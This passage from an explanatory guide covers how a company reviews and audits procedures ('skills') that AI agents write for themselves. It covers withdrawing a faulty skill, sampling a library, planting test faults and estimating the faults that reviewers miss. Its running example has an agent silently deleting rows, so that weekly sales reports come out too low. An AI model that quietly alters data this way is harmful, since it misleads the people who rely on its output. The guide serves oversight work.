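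| The way people do the work changes | The whole procedure, with the owner | Inference |
| A fixed period passes without any of these | At least one result with a known answer | Inference |

Switching models is a good reason to check skills again, although no source directly supports this. The benefit of the curated skills in SkillsBench varied widely with the model and harness, so a result from one model is poor evidence about the next. A switch also affects the entire library on the same day, so a company with 300 skills would have to begin with those that would do the most harm if they failed.

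The last row covers the sales report, which would trigger none of the other checks until someone complained. If the reviewer set a date for the next check when approving the skill, someone would have a reason to compare a report with the accounts. If these checks were six months apart, about 26 wrong reports would go out before the first check.

### What to do after finding a fault

If an accountant finally notices that the reports are 3% too low, the company has four things to do. The product documentation gives the commands for the first two. The other two are inference, though existing records help with them.

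1. **Withdraw the skill.** In both Hermes and OpenClaw, a user can archive a skill with one command, which removes it from use but keeps the files. An agent in the middle of a task may still have the old text in front of it, so the company should also stop running and scheduled jobs that rely on the skill. That precaution is inference.
2. **Restore an earlier version, if a good one exists.** OpenClaw can bring back any of the versions it has saved, and Hermes can undo a single change from its ledger. Both save the current state first, which preserves the faulty text for the investigation.
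3. **Trace the tasks that used the skill.** Someone has to correct the reports and tell the people who relied on them.
4. **Recheck related skills.** These are the skills from the same session and the ones that the same reviewer approved, as well as any that copied the faulty step.

Restoring an earlier version works when a later patch introduced the fault. The instruction to delete rows has been in the sales-report skill since its first version, so the company has to correct the text and approve it as a new proposal. Leaving the skill archived isn't enough, because the next export will again contain rows without a currency, the script will stop, and the agent may well delete the rows and save the same lesson under another name. The company should state in the corrected skill what these rows are, and keep the old export, with its known total, as a permanent test.

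Tracing the tasks that used the faulty skill is the hardest step. Hermes stores how often the agent has used each skill and when it last did so, but this doesn't identify the tasks. The ledger or version history can show when the fault entered the text, and the company would then have to search its session logs from that date for every time an agent loaded the skill. This is easy for a scheduled report, but it may be impossible for a skill that many agents load as needed unless the company has kept its logs and recorded the skill's version in them.

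The search also has to include work that builds on the results, such as the quarterly forecast.

For the last step, the company can often use Hermes' ledger to find what else the agent saved in the same session, when it was working from the same misunderstanding. If the gate recorded who approved the skill, the company can also list that person's other approvals. Skills that use the shop's export come first, because they could have faults that depend on the same missing knowledge. A reviewer who didn't know about the telephone orders may still have judged slide templates well.

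## How to sample a library and measure its reviewers

After the accountant finds the fault in the sales report, the company can recheck related skills, but it still doesn't know how many faults the rest of the library contains or what share of faulty proposals its reviewers normally stop (their catch rate). An auditor can estimate the number of faults from a random sample of approved skills. To estimate the catch rate, the company can plant faulty proposals in the queue or have two people review the same ones. The product documentation and studies described so far don't report using either method on people who approve skills. Anthropic's study of planted commands comes closest. Most of the evidence below comes from airport security, breast screening and software inspection.

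### Why an approval rate is not enough

Approval rates are easy to collect but are a poor guide to the quality of review. Suppose a company's reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 skill proposals, the same 97% as for Claude Code's permission prompts. Any of these situations would produce that rate:

| Situation | Faulty proposals | Faulty ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Catch rate | Faulty share of approved skills |
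|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent drafts, careful reading | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Weak drafts, hurried reading | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% | 17.5% |
| Weak drafts, random rejections | 200 | 6 | 24 | 3% | 20.0% |

An audit of approved skills can distinguish the first row from the other two. If an estimated 5% of the 970 approved skills are faulty, about 49 faults got through. If all 30 rejections were correct, the reviewers caught 30 of about 79 faults, or 38%. To test that assumption, the auditor also has to check some rejected proposals. The estimate also depends on how good the auditor is. If the auditor overlooks the same faults as the reviewers, the catch rate will look too high.

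### How many skills to check

If a share p of the skills is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen skills are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% or more of the skills in a library are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no faulty skills is at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, or less than one in twenty. For a fault rate of p, an auditor needs to check about 3/p skills to keep that chance below one in twenty.

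Auditors miss faults too. One who notices only 70% of them will find a fault in a random skill with probability 0.7 × p, so the sample has to be larger:

| Faulty share to rule out | Skills to check, perfect auditor | Skills to check, auditor who notices 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |

These numbers assume a very large library. In a small one, each sound skill the auditor sets aside makes the next one more likely to be faulty. In a library of 200 skills, ten of them faulty, a perfect auditor needs 51 checks instead of 59, and an auditor who notices 70% of faults needs about 73.

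A library can contain faulty skills even if a sample of it has none. If 1% of the skills were faulty, a reviewer who checked 59 would still find no faulty ones 55% of the time. If one of the 59 is faulty, the best estimate for the library is 1.7%, but the true share could plausibly be between almost zero and 9%.

The sample also has to be random. The arithmetic doesn't apply if reviewers choose which skills to show the auditor, or if the auditor picks familiar ones. At twelve minutes per skill, 59 checks take about twelve hours, and test runs or conversations with the skills' owners would add to that.

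The 70% figure is an average over all kinds of fault. For faults like the deleted telephone orders, checking fewer skills and comparing their results with the accounts helps more than taking a larger sample.

### Checking risky skills more often

It makes sense to check a larger share of high-risk skills, such as those that many people use or that have wide access. But the share of faulty skills in such a sample no longer represents the share in the whole library, so the auditor has to correct for the oversampling.

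In an invented library of 200 skills, 40 are high-risk. The auditor checks 30 of these and 30 of the other 160:

| Group | Skills | Checked | Found faulty | Skills that each checked one represents | Estimated faulty skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 40 | 30 | 6 | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| Other | 160 | 30 | 1 | 5.33 | 5.3 |
| Whole library | 200 | 60 | 7 | | 13.3 |

Seven of the 60 checked skills (11.7%) are faulty. Weighting each checked skill by the number of skills it represents corrects the estimate for the library to 13.3 faulty skills out of 200, or 6.7%.

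The disadvantage is that the estimate for ordinary skills is less certain. Finding one more faulty skill in that group's sample would raise the overall estimate from 6.7% to 9.3%, while finding one more in the high-risk sample would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points. The auditor also can't leave out any group, because reweighting can't correct for skills that had no chance of selection.

If a company cares more about how often its agents use faulty skills than about how many faulty skills there are, the auditor can pick random entries from the log of skill uses and check the skill behind each one. The faulty share of this sample directly estimates the share of uses that rely on a faulty skill. Because frequently used skills come up more often, the sample would rarely include the sales-report skill, which the agent uses only once a week, even though every manager reads the result.

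### Planting faults in the queue

A company can measure the catch rate directly by putting proposals with known faults into the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, a system that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the images of passengers' bags. They typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

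A skill gate could work in the same way:

1. The program takes a real proposal and makes a copy with one fault, such as an instruction to delete rows.
2. The reviewer sees the copy in place of the original and decides as usual.
3. The program records the decision, reveals the planted fault and shows the original proposal for a real decision.

Using a real proposal matters because people who review their own agent's drafts know what they recently asked it to do, so a draft about work that never happened would stand out. The program must also keep the copy away from the agent and refuse to install it, even if the reviewer approves or edits it. It must store the label "planted" where neither the reviewer nor the agent can see it.

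Buser and colleagues examined how much of the variation in screeners' scores on such tests reflects real differences in ability and how much is chance. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation to reflect real differences, as long as screeners found less than 90% of the images on average. This is good enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took 214 images on average.

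They also compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted threats may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones, and a reviewer's score on planted faults in skills may likewise overstate the share of real faults they catch.

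A single reviewer who decides on 20 proposals a day, 3% of them planted tests, would take about 167 working days to complete 100 tests. A company with five such reviewers could collect 100 results in about 33 working days by measuring them as a group. If the group caught 60 of the 100, its true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. With only 20 tests and 12 caught, the range would be 36% to 81%.

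A reviewer who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score on planted faults. To measure how often reviewers reject good skills, the company should also include some proposals that an earlier audit found sound, and count how many of them reviewers reject.

### Why reviewers may miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed it about four times as often when it appeared in 1% of images as when it appeared in 50%. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in trained screeners too.

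Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 breast X-rays with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the second session was a study, so the rarity of cancer wasn't the only difference.

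Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items just as well but needed much more evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests the average effect may be exaggerated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to drifting attention.

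All these studies are about finding something in an image, usually within seconds or minutes. Reviewing a skill also requires judging whether a procedure is right, so the effect could be smaller or larger. Faults were fairly common in the earlier example, at 20% of proposals, but a particular kind of fault can still be rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see vague descriptions but almost never see a command that deletes files might overlook such a command.

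### What to plant

Planted targets can make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 searches, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in another 50 searches, each with a planted T, and told them afterwards where it had been.

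In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. If a company plants only passwords and dangerous commands, its reviewers may get better at finding these but not at finding wrong steps. The planted faults should therefore include the kinds that earlier audits found, in roughly the same proportions. A version of the sales-report skill with different details would be a good one to plant.

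Planted faults also have to look real. In airport X-ray images, a planted bomb sometimes lies at an odd angle to the rest of the bag. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws of this kind in about one image in six. It estimates that without them screeners would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so the flaws make little difference. The effect could be larger for planted skills if, for example, one model writes all the faults in a style that reviewers learn to recognise.

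If reviewers read more carefully because they know about the planted faults, the measured catch rate is accurate while the company keeps planting them. It may be too high for the months before the test or after it ends.

### Objections to planted faults

Planted faults take little reviewing time away from real proposals. If 3% of proposals are planted, a reviewer with 120 minutes a day spends less than four minutes on them. Preparing 100 faults at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, and someone also has to confirm that each is really a fault. The company can show the same faults to several reviewers, but needs to replace them before people recognise them. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over four years, possibly because the screeners had become familiar with the images.

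The company could instead use this time for a second reviewer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the two options at equal workload in two laboratory experiments, using simple shapes in place of tumours. In one condition, two people examined every image. In the other, one person examined each image, and the researchers added enough planted targets that 44% of all images contained one. With planted targets, people seemed to find more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

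This is a good reason not to fill a queue with planted faults to try to improve review. It is a weaker reason not to plant a few for measurement, because the company needs to know how much the first reviewer misses before it can decide whether it needs a second.

Secret tests may also damage trust, because reviewers may feel that the company is trying to catch them out, especially if a low score affects their pay. A company can instead announce the tests without revealing which cases are planted. The airport screeners knew that the system monitored them, and the radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but they didn't know which cases were planted. The company can also explain each planted fault right after the decision and publish only group results, since few reviewers will see enough planted faults for a fair individual score.

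Feedback can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted threat. A reviewer who rejects a skill and learns that the skill wasn't a test should still treat the suspected fault as real.

### Estimating unseen faults from two reviews

Two reviewers who read the same proposals independently can estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and eight of these are the same. B found eight of A's 12 faults, which suggests that B finds about two thirds of all faults. If B's 10 faults are two thirds of the total, the total is 15:

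estimated total = A's faults × B's faults / shared faults = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults, so about one remains unseen. A caught 8 of the 10 faults that B found, a catch rate of 80%, and B caught 8 of the 12 that A found, a rate of 67%.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. Software engineers have used it for decades to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Context Engineering (2026)* applies the same reasoning to work that people produce with AI, which is closer to agent-written skills than those documents are. It calculates that two independent review tools that each find 55% of defects will together find about 80%.

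Both calculations assume that the reviews are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a fault if A found it, so the reviewers must not see each other's notes. Even then, they tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. Chen and Howe cite earlier research on rare targets in which, if one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 faults, ten obvious and ten subtle, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each obvious fault but only a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds ten faults, and both find 8.2 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of about 12, so the reviewers would conclude that they had found nearly everything when about eight faults remained. Faults that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the estimate.

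The estimate will also be too high if A concentrates on scripts and B on written instructions, because they will find few of the same faults. Small counts add to the uncertainty. If A and B had found six faults in common instead of eight, the estimated total would have been 20.

More complex versions of the method relax some of these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting (2018)* describes models that allow for bugs that differ in how hard they are to find, testers who differ in ability, or both. The basic formula already allows for reviewers of different ability, so the main advantage for skills would be allowing for faults of different difficulty. But such models need more reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment (2014)* puts the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection at four.

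Few companies have time to review every skill four times, but they could do this for a sample. If each review takes 12 minutes, four people reviewing the same 30 proposals need 24 hours in total, while two people need 12. The reviewers should record which faults each person found, not just how many, because the method depends on the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection (2017)* addresses the harder problem of estimating a defect rate without that information, which requires data from several inspected items.

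The company should choose a second reviewer who does different work from the first, so that the two are less likely to miss the same faults. If A is an administrator, B could be someone who takes telephone orders, even if that person finds fewer faults overall.
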